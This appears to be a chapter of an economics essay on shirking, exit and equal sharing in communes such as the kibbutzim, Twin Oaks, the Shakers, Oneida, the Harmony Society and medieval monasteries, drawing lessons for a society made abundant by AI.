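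A lower quota can mean that people work less, or only that fewer tasks count as work. In 2001 some members wanted credit for exercise or for the juggling class, arguing that the community valued these activities. Others objected that they would then have to work longer hours or give up control of their free time. The GEO account estimates that the quota could have been about twenty hours if the community had counted only work that earned money, but gardening and cooking would have become each person's own responsibility again.

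Members at Twin Oaks fill in their own labour sheets, and some round up more often than down. East Wind, a sister community in Missouri, monitors hours more closely. Its *Our Labor System* describes a quota of 35 hours and a database in which all members can see each other's hours. Elected managers may refuse to let a member claim hours in their area if they suspect abuse, though they very rarely do. Both communities still count hours, so a slow worker gets as much credit for an hour as a fast one.

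Twin Oaks has had more trouble filling responsible jobs than dirty ones. Managers get no extra credit or better rooms, and the community has sometimes struggled to find people for the role. Around 2001 a few members proposed extra credit for taking responsibility, but most seemed to prefer equality. The problem may go back to the start, since Time's *Twin Oaks*, written four years after the founding, noted that the most competent members were often the first to leave.

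Twin Oaks has also attracted people who like this kind of order. According to Salon's *I worked hard for no pay and I dug it* (2013), people joke that it is a home for "Type-A hippies", who get restless with too much idleness. An honour system may work well with a hundred such people but badly with a hundred chosen at random.

### Shaker shops and farms

Cosgel and Murray compared the Shakers' output with their costs, since neither hours nor opinions measure output. They found Shaker shops and farms in the handwritten returns of the United States manufacturing and agriculture censuses from 1850 to 1880. For comparison, they picked five other entries at random from each township where a census listed Shakers. They divided each business's revenue by its costs. Standard incentive theory predicts a lower ratio for the Shakers, who received the same food and lodging however hard they worked.

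| Revenue divided by cost | 1850 | 1860 | 1870 | 1880 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaker shops | 1.35 | 1.26 | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| Neighbouring shops | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Shaker farms | 3.42 | 3.41 | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| Neighbouring farms | 3.43 | 3.05 | 2.53 | 2.72 |

The farm ratios fall after 1860 partly because later censuses recorded more kinds of cost, so only comparisons within the same year are very informative. The Shaker shops did about as well as their neighbours throughout. Value added per worker was also similar in 1850, at 524 dollars for the Shakers and 563 for the others. But that year's sample had only 64 Shaker shops and 70 others, which varied considerably, so the Shakers could have been 20 per cent less productive without the difference being statistically significant.

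The Shaker farms' ratios matched their neighbours' in 1850 and 1860 and then fell well below them. Cosgel and Murray attribute this to the Shakers' larger holdings of capital. In 1850 the average Shaker farm had about six times as much capital as its neighbours, counting land, buildings, tools and livestock, and by 1880 ten times as much. In both groups, farms with more capital had lower ratios. Revenue per acre was nearly the same for Shakers and others in the two later years, so the Shaker land was still yielding well.

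This explanation is plausible, but communal ownership may still have been partly responsible. Shaker membership was falling, and the remaining members were older and more often women. A private farmer with too few workers might have sold some land, but a commune that held its property for God and for future members may have found that harder. The farm figures also do not show how hard each person worked, because the agricultural census did not record the amount of labour. The evidence from the shops is therefore more useful, and it shows no sign of serious shirking.

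The Shakers had a religious reason to work, which their founder Ann Lee expressed as "Put your hands to work and your hearts to God." In the formula, this would act like a lower *c*, since a person who regards work as worship gives up less by working. People who did not see work that way had little reason to join.

### When pay began to depend on skill

The pay reform shows what happens when an equal-sharing community starts to reward skill. Under equal sharing, the kibbutz in effect taxed members' earnings at 100 per cent. After the reform, members paid a marginal rate of 20 to 50 per cent, including the kibbutz's own levy and ordinary taxes, and each extra year of schooling raised earnings by about 8 per cent. Debt and better-paid jobs outside had pushed the kibbutzim towards reform, but they decided on it in different years.

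Abramitzky and Lavy (2013), in *How Responsive is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistributive Policies*, used this difference in timing to estimate the effect of reform on pupils' results. They studied 74 kibbutzim that reformed between 1998 and 2000 and 33 that reformed in 2003 or 2004. In each group they compared pupils who started tenth grade in 1995 or 1996, before any of the reforms, with pupils who started in 1999 or 2000, when only the early group had reformed or was doing so. They then subtracted the change in the late group from the change in the early one, to remove any improvement that was happening all over Israel. This method assumes that results in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the reforms. Results in both groups had followed the same trend in the years before, and the same comparison on two sets of pupils from before the reform found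 almost no effect.

After the reform, the average score in the national school-leaving exams rose by 3.55 points, from about 71. That is 0.17 of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 57 per cent of it. The share of pupils whose results qualified them for university rose by 6 percentage points, or about 12 per cent. Among pupils who spent all three years of high school under full earnings-based pay, that share rose by 10 percentage points, while among those under a partial reform it hardly rose. Boys and the children of less educated parents seemed to respond more than other pupils, but the differences were not statistically significant.

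Kibbutz pupils mostly attended schools outside the kibbutz with pupils from other villages, so better teaching is an unlikely explanation. Abramitzky and Lavy also checked whether a loss of communal spirit might have changed pupils' plans. They accounted for when each kibbutz began charging for meals, electricity, laundry and health insurance, and the estimates barely changed. They could not fully separate the effect of promised higher pay from the effects of changes in parents' incomes or in social pressure to study. Over the following decade, pupils from the early group were 7 percentage points more likely to enrol at an academic college, but no more likely to enrol at a university.

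*The Effect of Changes in the Skill Premium on College Degree Attainment*, a later study by Abramitzky, Lavy and Segev, looked at people who had already left school. It compared members aged 22 to 27 in 32 kibbutzim that reformed early and 29 that reformed late, before and after the early reforms, and followed each group for four years. In the late-reforming kibbutzim, 8.2 per cent of the later group took a bachelor's degree in those four years. Reform raised the figure by 3.3 points, or 40 per cent. Science degrees, including engineering and computing, accounted for all the increase. They rose by 3.8 points from a base of 2.2 per cent, while humanities degrees did not change and social science degrees fell slightly.

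Both sexes took more degrees, and women moved towards the sciences even more than men did. The study cannot show how many of the new science graduates would otherwise have studied something else and how many would have taken no degree. Members of late-reforming kibbutzim may have seen the change coming and started to study early, but the results were similar when Abramitzky and colleagues used young adults in Tel Aviv, who had no kibbutz reform to anticipate, for comparison.

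### If machines picked the oranges

If AI makes goods abundant, the orange-picking problem mostly disappears. When robots pick nearly all the oranges, another hour of a member's work might add only 5 shekels' worth. That is less than the 40 shekels an hour of rest is worth, so the community loses nothing by letting the member sleep. Free riding does harm only when the missing work would have been worth doing, and abundance removes most such work from farms and factories.

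Some work would remain, such as settling disputes, looking after people who want a human carer, and checking what the machines do. Neighbours find it hard to judge how well this work is done, and Twin Oaks had trouble finding people to take responsibility for much smaller things. A single lapse could also be very expensive. If ten million people share equally and an inattentive overseer causes a loss of a billion shekels, the overseer loses only 100 shekels. Salaried overseers do not pay for such losses either, but they can lose their salary, so a society without wages would need another penalty or a strong sense of duty.

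The schooling studies address another worry, that people may stop learning if skill earns nothing. Read in reverse, they suggest that exam results would get somewhat worse and considerably fewer people would study science and engineering, but not that learning would collapse. In all four censuses from 1961 to 1995, kibbutz members had more years of schooling on average than a comparable group of Jews in cities and other villages, also mostly of European origin or born in Israel. This was mainly because almost everyone on a kibbutz finished school. Members were a little less likely than others to hold a degree, but the lack of pay was not the only cause. For many years kibbutzim did not let members go to college, and later they allowed only subjects that the kibbutz needed.

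Some of this learning was probably for its own sake. The share of members taking humanities degrees was the same before and after the reform, so those who chose them seem to have had reasons other than pay. The reform's effect on degrees was largest, at 18 percentage points, among members who had taken advanced mathematics at school. Most of them had finished school before the reform, so they had learned difficult mathematics when it would not have raised their income in the kibbutz. With the reform, more of them went on to take a degree, particularly in science.

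But a kibbutz teenager who studied mathematics in 1990 could leave and earn a good salary in Tel Aviv. Abramitzky and colleagues acknowledge that this option gave education some financial value even before the reform. Under abundance there would be no well-paid job to leave for, so the fall in learning could be larger than the studies imply. Kibbutz pupils also sat the same exams as other Israelis, in schools that prepared them for a country where qualifications mattered. A whole society without pay for skill would need its own reasons to set such standards.

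A community can also decide to treat learning as work. Bernhards, who spent several weeks at Twin Oaks, lists learning a new skill among the activities that earn labour credits there, alongside making tofu and looking after cows (*Integrating the Individual and Community*, 2013). As with other work credited by the hour, it would be easier to check that someone sat in the classroom than that they paid attention. But the community can set an exam, which it can't do for most other work whose quality is hard to see.

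## When hired workers or an endowment supported the community

Some communities avoided shirking by having other people do much of the work. Tenants and servants supported the monks of Westminster Abbey, hired workers staffed the workshops at Oneida, and the last members of the Harmony Society lived on railway and oil investments. These are the nearest historical cases to AI-driven abundance, since members kept their board and lodging whether or not the community needed their labour. The comparison is imperfect because people still did the work, and people can rebel or leave for something better.

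### Dinner at Westminster

Westminster Abbey's estates gave its monks an income comparable to the aristocracy's. According to the abbey itself, the number of monks ranged from about 30 to 60 over the centuries, and there were also many lay servants. By the late Middle Ages, the monks had replaced the manual work Benedict prescribed with more study, and they also sang services in church.

The historian Barbara Harvey used the abbey's records to reconstruct how its monks lived. Her obituary, *Author dedicated to the life of Monks* (2025), reports that each monk was entitled to 7,375 calories a day, with a gallon of ale to drink. The midday meal alone could include nearly three pounds of meat. God Gossip's *The medieval monks who 'delighted in fatness'* reports that by the fifteenth century the abbey spent about £11 a year on food for each monk, as much as a well-paid parish priest earned.

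These figures are for the food the kitchen provided, which was probably much more than the monks ate. They needed only 55 per cent of it, or about 4,050 calories, which is still a lot for men who took little exercise. Much of the rest probably went to servants and to the poor at the gate.

Many of the monks at Westminster Abbey died in their forties, and life expectancy there fell by about ten years during the fifteenth century. Plague may explain the fall better than diet does, because it returned repeatedly in that century and men living so close together would easily have infected one another. Skeletons from monastic cemeteries do show bone disease linked to obesity. But *A Hermit's Cookbook*, a Times Higher Education review of a book on monastic food, mentions that Westminster monks were already eating meat four times a week by the thirteenth century, so their rich diet was at least a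 century old when life expectancy began to fall.

Eating meat also broke the Rule, which allowed it only to the very weak. Monasteries got round this by building a second dining room, the misericord, and treating the ban as if it applied only to the first. Monastic life also became less equal, as the abbot had his own estates and household, and the monks received cash from royal endowments despite Benedict's ban on private property.

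Westminster still attracted recruits. The first twelve monks arrived in about 960, and there were 24 when Henry VIII dissolved the monastery in 1540. A community can evidently live on other people's work for centuries without breaking up, if it keeps its estates. But few houses were this rich. The annual income of White Ladies Priory, a house of canonesses, was not much more than Westminster spent on feeding one monk.

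### The lay brothers' revolts

The Cistercians meant to support themselves by their own labour, far from towns, but they also wanted to attend a full day of services. According to The Cistercians in Yorkshire, a University of Sheffield website, they realised in about 1115 that they could not do both and look after their livestock too. They began to admit lay brothers, mostly peasants, who took vows of obedience and ran the farms while the monks prayed. Rievaulx, in Yorkshire, had about 240 lay brothers and 140 monks in the mid-twelfth century, and on feast days they packed the church "like bees in a hive", according to the same site's *The decline of the lay-brotherhood*.

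Lay brothers belonged to the order, but as its lower class. They had separate quarters, and in 1181 the order forbade them to take part in electing abbots. Caesarius of Heisterbach, a Cistercian of the early thirteenth century, recorded their angry demands for beds, pillows and boots. When the abbot of Cymmer, in Wales, banned ale in 1195, his lay brothers stole his horse. At Margam in 1206, the lay brothers pulled the cellarer from his horse and chased him and the abbot for several miles. They then barricaded themselves in the monks' dormitory and refused to give the monks food. The chronicler Gerald of Wales blamed the abbot's injustices and a ban on beer, but the database entry for the revolt, Monastic Wales' *Event detail for site*, treats the true reason as unknown.

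James Donnelly, whose 1949 study long shaped opinion of the lay brothers, counted 138 revolts by lay brothers and monks between 1168 and 1308. He thought that the difficulty of keeping lay brothers in order did much to end the institution. But the order had some 540 houses by the end of the twelfth century, so his total of about one revolt a year means roughly one every five hundred years for an average abbey. The order's statutes used the same word for small offences as for riots, which may have inflated the count, but they recorded only the trouble that reached the order's central assembly.

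The later historian James France argued that the monks were no better disciplined. Russo, who reviewed France's book, quotes his view that the incidents point to a "general crisis in the Order" rather than to resentment among lay brothers. Deciding between France and Donnelly would require counting the offenders in each group and allowing for how large each group was. In an abbey with the same mix of monks and lay brothers as Rievaulx, lay brothers would have caused 63 per cent of the incidents even if they had been no more unruly than the monks. Birkett, another reviewer, finds France's argument convincing but notes that he relies heavily on moral tales from around 1200 and gives little attention to the period after 1250, when the lay brothers were disappearing.

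By then serfdom was breaking up, and a peasant who could lease his own land had less reason to take vows and farm an abbey's. The Black Death further reduced the number of lay brothers, but David Knowles points out in *Developments within the orders* (1979) that their number had already fallen in most places before 1350.

The abbeys also needed the lay brothers less. In 1208 the order let its houses lease out distant land, and in 1224 it relaxed the conditions, so rents gradually replaced the lay brothers' labour. Donnelly suggested that the lay brothers who rebelled in Flanders in 1302 and 1308 were protesting against abbots who leased the farms to outsiders and wanted to be rid of the brothers. If he was right, those revolts are much closer than the fights over ale to what automation might provoke, because the rebels were complaining that the abbey had stopped needing them.

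### Oneida's hired hands

Members of the Oneida Community did their own work at first, and the community lost money. By 1857 it had used up about $40,000 of the roughly $108,000 that members had brought. A steel animal trap designed by one member, Sewell Newhouse, saved it. Orders soon exceeded what the members could make, and in the 1860s they began to hire their neighbours. By 1870 they employed about 200 people, two for every three members, counting children.

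The members still managed the workshops, kept the accounts, travelled as salesmen and changed jobs often, while outsiders did more and more of the routine labour. This left members time for an orchestra, plays and evening classes, and the community could afford to send some of its young men to Yale. The hired workers were reasonably well paid by local standards, but they had no share in the property and no say in how the members ran it.

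In the 1870s members disagreed over Noyes's authority and who should succeed him, while clergymen outside the community campaigned against complex marriage. Noyes fled to Canada in 1879, and the community gave up complex marriage that summer. Members then formed couples, who had reason to worry about what their own children would inherit.

On 1 January 1881 a new company, Oneida Community Limited, took over property worth 600,000 dollars. Members received shares according to what they had brought in and how long they had belonged, so someone who had arrived with a farm in 1850 did much better than a young woman who had grown up there and worked in the kitchen. The hired workers received no shares. The company also agreed to support the children until they were sixteen.

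Prosperity probably affected how Oneida ended more than it caused the end. Members of a poor commune who can no longer stand each other have little to keep them from scattering. Oneida's members had a profitable business to protect, and forming a company let them stop living in common without closing the factories. The company was still making tableware in the early twenty-first century.

### The Harmony Society's fortune

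The Harmonists earned their money by hard work, mainly in textiles, and in old age lived off what they had invested in oil wells, railways and the factory town of Beaver Falls. They hired people to do the heavier work in their own village of Economy, near Pittsburgh. The journalist Charles Nordhoff, who visited in the 1870s, found about 110 members, hardly any under forty, living in comfort and doing light work.

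Idleness doesn't seem to have made the members quarrelsome. Their worst split came in 1832, when most of them still worked for a living. About a third left with a self-styled count who had promised an easier life, including marriage. No comparable split occurred in the decades when the community was rich. Members continued to share equally, although the trustees who managed the investments had far more power than anyone else.

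Recruitment was what failed. Celibacy meant that the society had no children of its own to replace the dead, but monasteries were celibate too and found novices for centuries. The Harmonists' money gave them a further reason to keep people out. Suppose that each of *N* members produces goods worth *y* a year and that investments bring in *E*. Each member's equal share is then

*y* + *E/N*

If the group lives entirely by its own work, *E* is zero, and a newcomer who works as hard as everyone else doesn't make the others poorer. But if 100 members share an investment income of $100,000, each receives $1,000, and admitting another 100 people would halve that. The members would also have to judge whether applicants were joining for the faith or for the money.

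The Harmonists did turn applicants away, but this may have had little to do with money. George Rapp had taught them to expect Christ's return very soon, so they may have seen little need for a next generation.

Former members began to fight over the fortune long before the last Harmonist died. In 1818 the society had burned the book that recorded what each family had contributed, so that nobody could claim to have given more than anyone else. People who left sued for a share anyway. Three of these disputes reached the United States Supreme Court, and the society won them all. In the last case, decided in 1902, the court held that the heirs of former members had no claim. By then only a few members remained, and John Duss, a trustee, had sold most of the investments to pay the society's debts. Duss left in 1903 with a large settlement, and the survivors dissolved the society in 1905. Pennsylvania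 then claimed what was left, arguing that the property had no rightful private owner, and in 1916 the state accepted part of the old village as a settlement.

### Kibbutz factories

Kibbutz members opposed hiring because they regarded living off another person's labour as exploitation. Goshen's vote to hire workers for its cotton was a small breach of this rule, and industrial growth led to much larger ones. After 1948 the government pressed the kibbutzim to give jobs to new immigrants, and many kibbutz factories came to need more workers than their members could supply. By the late 1960s roughly half of kibbutz factory workers were hired, though the share varied widely between the kibbutz federations. Groups of kibbutzim also set up regional plants that ginned cotton or packed fruit, mostly with hired labour, which let a kibbutz profit from wage workers without employing them on the kibbutz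 itself.

Members tended to take the managerial and technical jobs. Many hired workers came from nearby development towns, where the state had settled immigrants from North Africa and the Middle East. A member and an employee might work on the same production line, but only the member was a part-owner with a vote in the general assembly. People in the towns resented this, and in 1981 the prime minister, Menachem Begin, appealed to their resentment when he mocked kibbutz members as millionaires with swimming pools.

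The kibbutzim faced a version of the Harmonists' problem. When a kibbutz factory made a profit on a hired worker, the existing members kept that profit as long as the worker remained an employee, but had to share it if the worker joined. This gave a successful kibbutz a financial reason to hire people instead of admitting them. The new members that kibbutzim did admit were mostly spouses or youth-movement graduates, and seldom hired factory workers.

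The kibbutz federations, however, discouraged hiring because it conflicted with the principle of equality, and some factories bought automatic machinery so that they could manage without outsiders. The proportion of hired workers fell in the 1970s. It rose again later, especially after the pay reform removed much of the objection to wages.

Hiring may have helped bring about that reform, since members who supervise wage earners all day may come to think of their own work in terms of wages. But kibbutzim had employed outsiders for about forty years before they gave up equal sharing, and the debt crisis of the 1980s came much closer to that change.

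### What the Hutterites did with their tractors

The Hutterites bought machines but kept doing their own work, and they hire few outsiders. They dress plainly and have tried to keep out television, but they farm with some of the largest tractors and combines on the prairies. As the machines improved, a grain farm needed fewer men, while Hutterite women in the middle of the twentieth century had about ten children each, so colonies had more workers than jobs.

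The colonies responded by taking on more kinds of work. Many expanded into pigs, poultry and eggs, and later, as farmland became expensive, into manufacturing products such as roof trusses, ventilation equipment and furniture. Women still take turns cooking and baking for the communal dining hall. Dividing a colony also helps, because the new one needs its own minister, farm manager, mechanic and head cook, which doubles the number of responsible posts for the same number of people. Families have also become much smaller.

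The colonies have grown from a few hundred people in the 1870s to their present size while still sharing equally, which is good evidence that labour-saving machinery does not by itself undermine a community. But the new work was useful because outsiders paid for the trusses and eggs. If robots everywhere made trusses for next to nothing, a colony would have to invent work whose products nobody outside wanted to buy. The Hutterites might well do that, since they regard work as a religious discipline, but so far they have not had to.

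### Was it the money?

It is hard to tell from the cases in this table whether riches ruin religious communities, as moralists have often said, because the cases differ in so many ways.

| | Lived on others' work or investments | Celibate | Loss of belief | Hostility from outside | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westminster Abbey | Yes | Yes | Some laxity | Yes | Dissolved by the king, 1540 |
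| Oneida | Partly | No | Yes, among the young | Yes | Became a company, 1881 |
| Harmony Society | Yes, in later decades | Yes | Little sign of it | Mainly lawsuits | Dissolved, 1905 |
| Kibbutzim | Partly | No | Yes | Some | Mostly adopted the pay reform |
| Hutterites | No | No | Little sign of it | Yes | Still growing |

The Hutterites are the only community here that neither lived on others' work nor lost its recruits, which fits the moralists' view. But they are also the only one that combined large families with a strong shared faith, and either could explain their growth. Hostility alone doesn't destroy a community, since Alberta restricted the Hutterites' land purchases for about thirty years and they kept growing.

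Celibacy explains the Harmony Society's end at least as well as wealth does. The Shakers, who were also celibate, dwindled over much the same period without a comparable fortune. A celibate group needs a steady supply of recruits. Medieval monasteries had one because the society around them was Christian and families were glad to place a son there. The Harmonists, a German-speaking sect in industrial Pennsylvania, had no such supply.

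At Oneida, the effects of wealth are hard to separate from those of lost belief. The community's profits sent young men to college, and some of them, including Noyes's son Theodore, came back doubting its religion. Money may therefore have weakened belief by paying for education. But many young Americans who had never lived in a commune also lost their faith in the 1870s, and a single case can't show whether Oneida's members would have kept theirs if the community had been poorer. Among the kibbutzim, where there are enough cases to compare, richer communities were more likely to keep equal sharing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that wealth itself dissolves communal life, though members of a rich kibbutz also had more to lose by leaving.

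The best data come from *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008), which traced 150 abbeys in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. They lasted 463 years on average. Outside events, chiefly the Reformation and later seizures by states, ended 53 per cent of them. Internal failures ended about 26 per cent. These included bankruptcy, slack discipline and monks turning their abbey into a collegiate church, whose members could own property. Most of the rest still exist.

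Outsiders appear to have ended about twice as many abbeys as the monks themselves did. But Rost and colleagues acknowledge that excessive wealth may have turned opinion against the monasteries and so contributed to the closures. If so, some of the 53 per cent should be attributed to wealth. The 26 per cent is also probably lower than it would have been without outside interference, because an abbey that a state closed in 1803 could not go bankrupt in 1850.

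### Who would own the machines?

The lay brothers rebelled because they had grievances. A robot that ploughs a field has none, so an automated society would have no direct counterpart to these revolts unless AI systems have interests of their own. But the rebels at Margam could also starve the monks out because they controlled the food, and a company or ministry that ran the machines would have the same power, whether or not the machines had interests.

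Disputes over who owns the source of income would be almost the same in a society supported by machines. Oneida divided its property by contribution and length of membership, which it could do because it had kept records. The Harmonists destroyed their records, and a fortune built by hundreds of people ended up belonging to the few who lived longest. Neither method offers much to someone born after the machines are running, who did not help pay for them and whose labour nobody needs.

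Giving every inhabitant an equal share would solve that problem but bring back the one about newcomers. If machines earn 1,000 billion shekels a year for ten million people, each gets 100,000, and if another million arrive, each gets about 91,000. Immigrants today can answer that they will work and pay taxes, but that argument loses most of its force when nobody's work is worth much. Shares would hold steady only if the machines' income grew along with the population, which could happen if robots can cheaply build more robots. Newcomers would then take no bread or furniture from anyone, though more people would still have to share the land near the sea.

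## Who leaves an equal community, and what keeps the rest

A community that lived by its own work had a financial reason to keep its most productive members, whereas the Harmonists had a financial reason to refuse newcomers. An engineer on a kibbutz brought in more than the equal share each member received, so everyone else became poorer if the engineer moved to Tel Aviv. Disapproval in the dining hall could get people to work, but it did little to stop them leaving, since anyone who left would soon have new neighbours.

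### The decision to stay

Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, treats the kibbutz as a kind of insurance. In his model, young people agree to share everything before they know who will be good at earning money. They put their property into a common fund and cannot take it back. Later they learn what they could earn elsewhere, and they are free to leave. Equal sharing benefits those who turn out to earn little at the expense of those who could earn a lot, so the most productive members are the most likely to leave.

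Put informally, a member stays as long as

*e* + *g* + *b* + *m* ≥ *w*

Here *e* is the member's equal share, *g* is what the shared facilities are worth to them, *b* is their attachment to the community, *m* is the cost of leaving and *w* is the wage they could earn outside. All five are in shekels a month, so *m* is a one-off cost spread over the years the member expects to live elsewhere.

Abramitzky's formal model contains only earnings and common wealth. Suppose half the members could earn 10,000 shekels a month and the other half 4,000. Equal sharing gives each member 7,000, so the better earners stay only if the common wealth is worth at least another 3,000 a month to each member, which only a rich kibbutz can afford.

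Debt works like negative wealth. Suppose a kibbutz has 100 engineers, 100 teachers and 100 dairy workers, who each bring in 10,000, 7,000 and 4,000 shekels a month respectively and could earn the same outside. Each member values the shared facilities at 1,500 shekels and their attachment to the kibbutz at 1,000, and leaving would cost them another 1,000. The kibbutz then has to start repaying debt at 300,000 shekels a month.

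| Shekels a month | Before the debt | With the debt | After the engineers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 7,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Total value of staying | 10,500 | 9,500 | 7,500 |
| Engineers (10,000 outside) | Stay | Leave | |
| Teachers (7,000 outside) | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Dairy workers (4,000 outside) | Stay | Stay | Stay |

The debt reduces each member's share by 1,000 shekels. The engineers' departure reduces it by another 2,000, because the kibbutz loses its best earners and has fewer people to repay the same debt. The teachers are now only 500 shekels away from leaving too, and any who stayed mainly because of friends among the engineers may go as well.

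The kibbutz could have kept the engineers by paying them 6,500 shekels. That would have left 5,750 for everyone else instead of 4,000, so even the dairy workers had a reason to vote for unequal pay. They would have gained because attachment and the cost of leaving let the kibbutz keep engineers for less than they could earn outside. In Abramitzky's formal model, which leaves out attachment, able members stay only if they are paid their full outside wage, and the others end up with the same amount whether those members stay or leave.

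### Who left and who came

Israel's statistical office linked a 4 per cent sample of people across the censuses of 1983 and 1995, both taken before the pay reform. The sample included 1,577 Jewish kibbutz residents aged 21 to 54 in 1983. Of these, 343 (22 per cent) had left by 1995, or about 2 per cent a year.

Better educated and more skilled people were more likely to leave, as the model predicts. People who had at least finished high school were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave. People in academic or managerial jobs were over 8 points more likely to leave, and those in unskilled jobs were over 9 points less likely. In the city, leavers earned more than city natives with similar recorded characteristics. Abramitzky (2008), in *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, also found that leavers with little education earned more than their schooling would predict, so they probably had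 abilities the census did not record.

Educated people leave villages in many countries, whether or not the villagers share their incomes. But the difference in education between those who left and those who stayed was larger on kibbutzim than in other rural parts of Israel, which is fairly good evidence that equal sharing contributed to educated members leaving. It is less clear how much education itself caused people to leave, because some members may have studied so that they would be able to leave.

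The years from 1983 to 1995 included the worst of the kibbutzim's debt crisis. Braude (2019), in a review of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, warns against generalising from such a short period to the kibbutz's whole history. The statistical office did not reveal which kibbutz each person came from, to protect their privacy, so nobody could use these data to check whether the kibbutzim with the most debt lost their most able members.

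The same inequality predicts who will want to join. A dairy worker earning 4,000 shekels in a town would gain from an equal share of 7,000, while an engineer would lose. In the same pair of censuses, people who moved to a kibbutz had previously earned about 20 per cent less than those who did not, an average of 25,877 old shekels against 32,120. They also had less wealth and had worked fewer hours.

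Only 90 of the 16,789 people in this part of the sample moved to a kibbutz, partly because kibbutzim were selective. Many had tried a more open policy in the early 1980s, and members complained that the newcomers were less able. From the middle of the decade, a central office screened applicants, who also had to live on the kibbutz for a trial period. People with little education were no more likely than others to get in, probably because the office turned them away. Past earnings were harder to check than education. Low earners were not necessarily less able, though, because someone who cares little about money might both work short hours and find a kibbutz appealing.

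### What held the others

About four fifths of the members in the sample stayed, and people left kibbutzim at a lower rate than they left other rural places. They may have liked living there, but leaving was also expensive. Members had no savings and no house to sell, and they received only a modest sum when they left. Their parents had no property either, so they could not help them or leave them anything. Oneida's members could divide their property and live apart, but the standard kibbutz by-laws forbade distributing a kibbutz's property even if the kibbutz dissolved.

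The founders gave up private property because they were socialists, and there is little reason to think they meant to trap one another. But having no private property made it hard for members to leave, especially in a rich kibbutz.

Shared facilities were a gentler way to keep people. A kibbutz usually had a swimming pool, tennis or basketball courts and a cultural centre, which most other villages of its size lacked. Only members could use them, so they made staying more attractive, and members who left could not take them along. They probably became less of a reason to stay as other Israelis grew richer and could afford such things themselves.

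Education was more awkward, because a kibbutz lost a graduate's salary if the graduate left. This helps to explain why kibbutzim restricted what members could study. Agronomy was useful mainly on a farm, whereas a law degree would have been just as useful in a city office. But a kibbutz that refused to pay for a law degree might also lose the member who wanted one. Working inside the kibbutz made members less likely to leave, since they would have to change home and job at the same time and knew less about outside jobs.

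Most leavers were between 20 and 40, and very few were over 45. Someone who starts again at 25 has forty years of higher wages to make up for the lost savings, while someone who does so at 55 has perhaps ten. In the inequality, *m* rises with age, so the older members of a kibbutz depended most on the younger ones staying.

This makes low departure rates hard to interpret. A 60-year-old member who stayed in 1990 may have loved the kibbutz or had nowhere else to live. The founders had a legal right to leave, but it became harder to use every year.

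### From cheap loans to pay reform

From the 1970s the kibbutzim borrowed heavily, mostly for housing. Children had slept in separate children's houses, and parents who wanted them at home needed bigger flats. Kibbutzim also borrowed to expand their factories and improve their dining halls and swimming pools. The loans were very cheap because lenders often did not link them to inflation, which was approaching 450 per cent a year in Israel by 1984. At that rate a fixed debt loses more than four fifths of its real value in a year, before interest.

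In 1985 the government linked loans to the price index and raised interest rates sharply to stop inflation, and many kibbutzim suddenly had debts they could not repay. Some had also lost money when bank shares crashed in 1983, or when an investment adviser many kibbutzim had hired to protect their savings from inflation went bankrupt.

Before 1989, the kibbutzim guaranteed one another's debts, and their members had much the same standard of living everywhere. From that year, a board set up by the government, the banks and the kibbutzim ended this guarantee, so each kibbutz had to rely on its own resources. A first debt settlement failed. According to Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism*, 214 kibbutzim gradually joined a second one, which began in 1997 and forgave a large part of the loans.

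The state had also become less willing to help. Labor governments had begun to favour private investment in the 1960s, and the right-wing Likud, which took power in 1977, gave priority to settlements in the West Bank. Cheap borrowing hid the change for some years, and the late 1970s and early 1980s were probably the kibbutz's most prosperous years. In the mid-1990s, a technology boom raised the salaries engineers and programmers could earn in the cities.

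These events changed nearly every term of the inequality in a way that made leaving more attractive. Debt and weaker state support reduced the equal share, and the technology boom raised the wage that the most able members could earn outside. Attachment was also falling, since the second and third generations were less committed to socialism than the founders. Each kibbutz faced a different mixture of these pressures, so it is hard to say which mattered most. But the technology boom alone cannot explain why some kibbutzim changed and others did not, because Israel is small and a programmer from any kibbutz could look for work in the same cities.

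Braude adds that kibbutzim depended on farming and traditional manufacturing, which did badly in Israel from the 1980s. He suggests that equal pay may have partly caused this dependence. If equal pay discourages people from studying, a community may end up with industries that need few graduates. The later effects of the pay reform on science degrees make this plausible, though kibbutzim also farmed for historical reasons.

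To adopt the pay reform, a kibbutz had to change its articles. The change needed 75 per cent of the votes at a meeting attended by at least two thirds of the members, and a state registrar had to confirm that it protected the weak. Debate took about two years on average. Many kibbutzim voted more than once before they reached the majority, and in some the losing side went to court.

In a renewing kibbutz, the members who worked outside, about a quarter of them all, now kept their after-tax salaries. The kibbutz paid those who worked inside roughly what similar workers earned elsewhere. A levy on everyone's pay supported older members and those who earned very little.

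### Wealth against socialist belief

Abramitzky could test the model because the debt crisis left kibbutzim that had lived at similar standards with very different amounts of wealth. He argues that these differences were largely due to luck, such as when a kibbutz had taken out its loans and what its finance officer had guessed about inflation. He combined credit ratings, fixed capital and a government assessment into a single wealth score for 184 kibbutzim. He then compared kibbutzim of similar size, age and household structure to see which still shared equally in the early 2000s.

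A kibbutz with average wealth had about a 14 per cent chance of keeping equal sharing, compared with about 26 per cent for one that was one standard deviation richer. In the years when all kibbutzim still shared equally, a smaller share of members also left the richer ones. Each step up in a kibbutz's credit rating was associated with an exit rate 0.57 to 0.89 percentage points lower, depending on which other factors Abramitzky controlled for.

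The assumption that these debts were bad luck may be wrong, since a kibbutz might have fallen into debt because its members were careless or had already stopped caring about it. Abramitzky and colleagues later checked whether the hardest-hit kibbutzim had been less socialist before the crisis. They compared how members had voted, which federation each kibbutz belonged to and how early it had moved its children out of the children's houses, and found hardly any difference. Larger kibbutzim did come through the crisis better, so the debts were not purely luck, but these checks make it unlikely that weak socialist belief caused both the debts and the pay reform.

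Belief influenced whether a kibbutz kept equal sharing. Most secular kibbutzim belonged to one of two federations, the Takam or the more socialist Kibbutz Artzi. Those in Kibbutz Artzi were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal sharing. In some of Abramitzky's 2007 estimates that account for differences in wealth, the gap is about half as large, and with certain measures of wealth it is no longer statistically significant.

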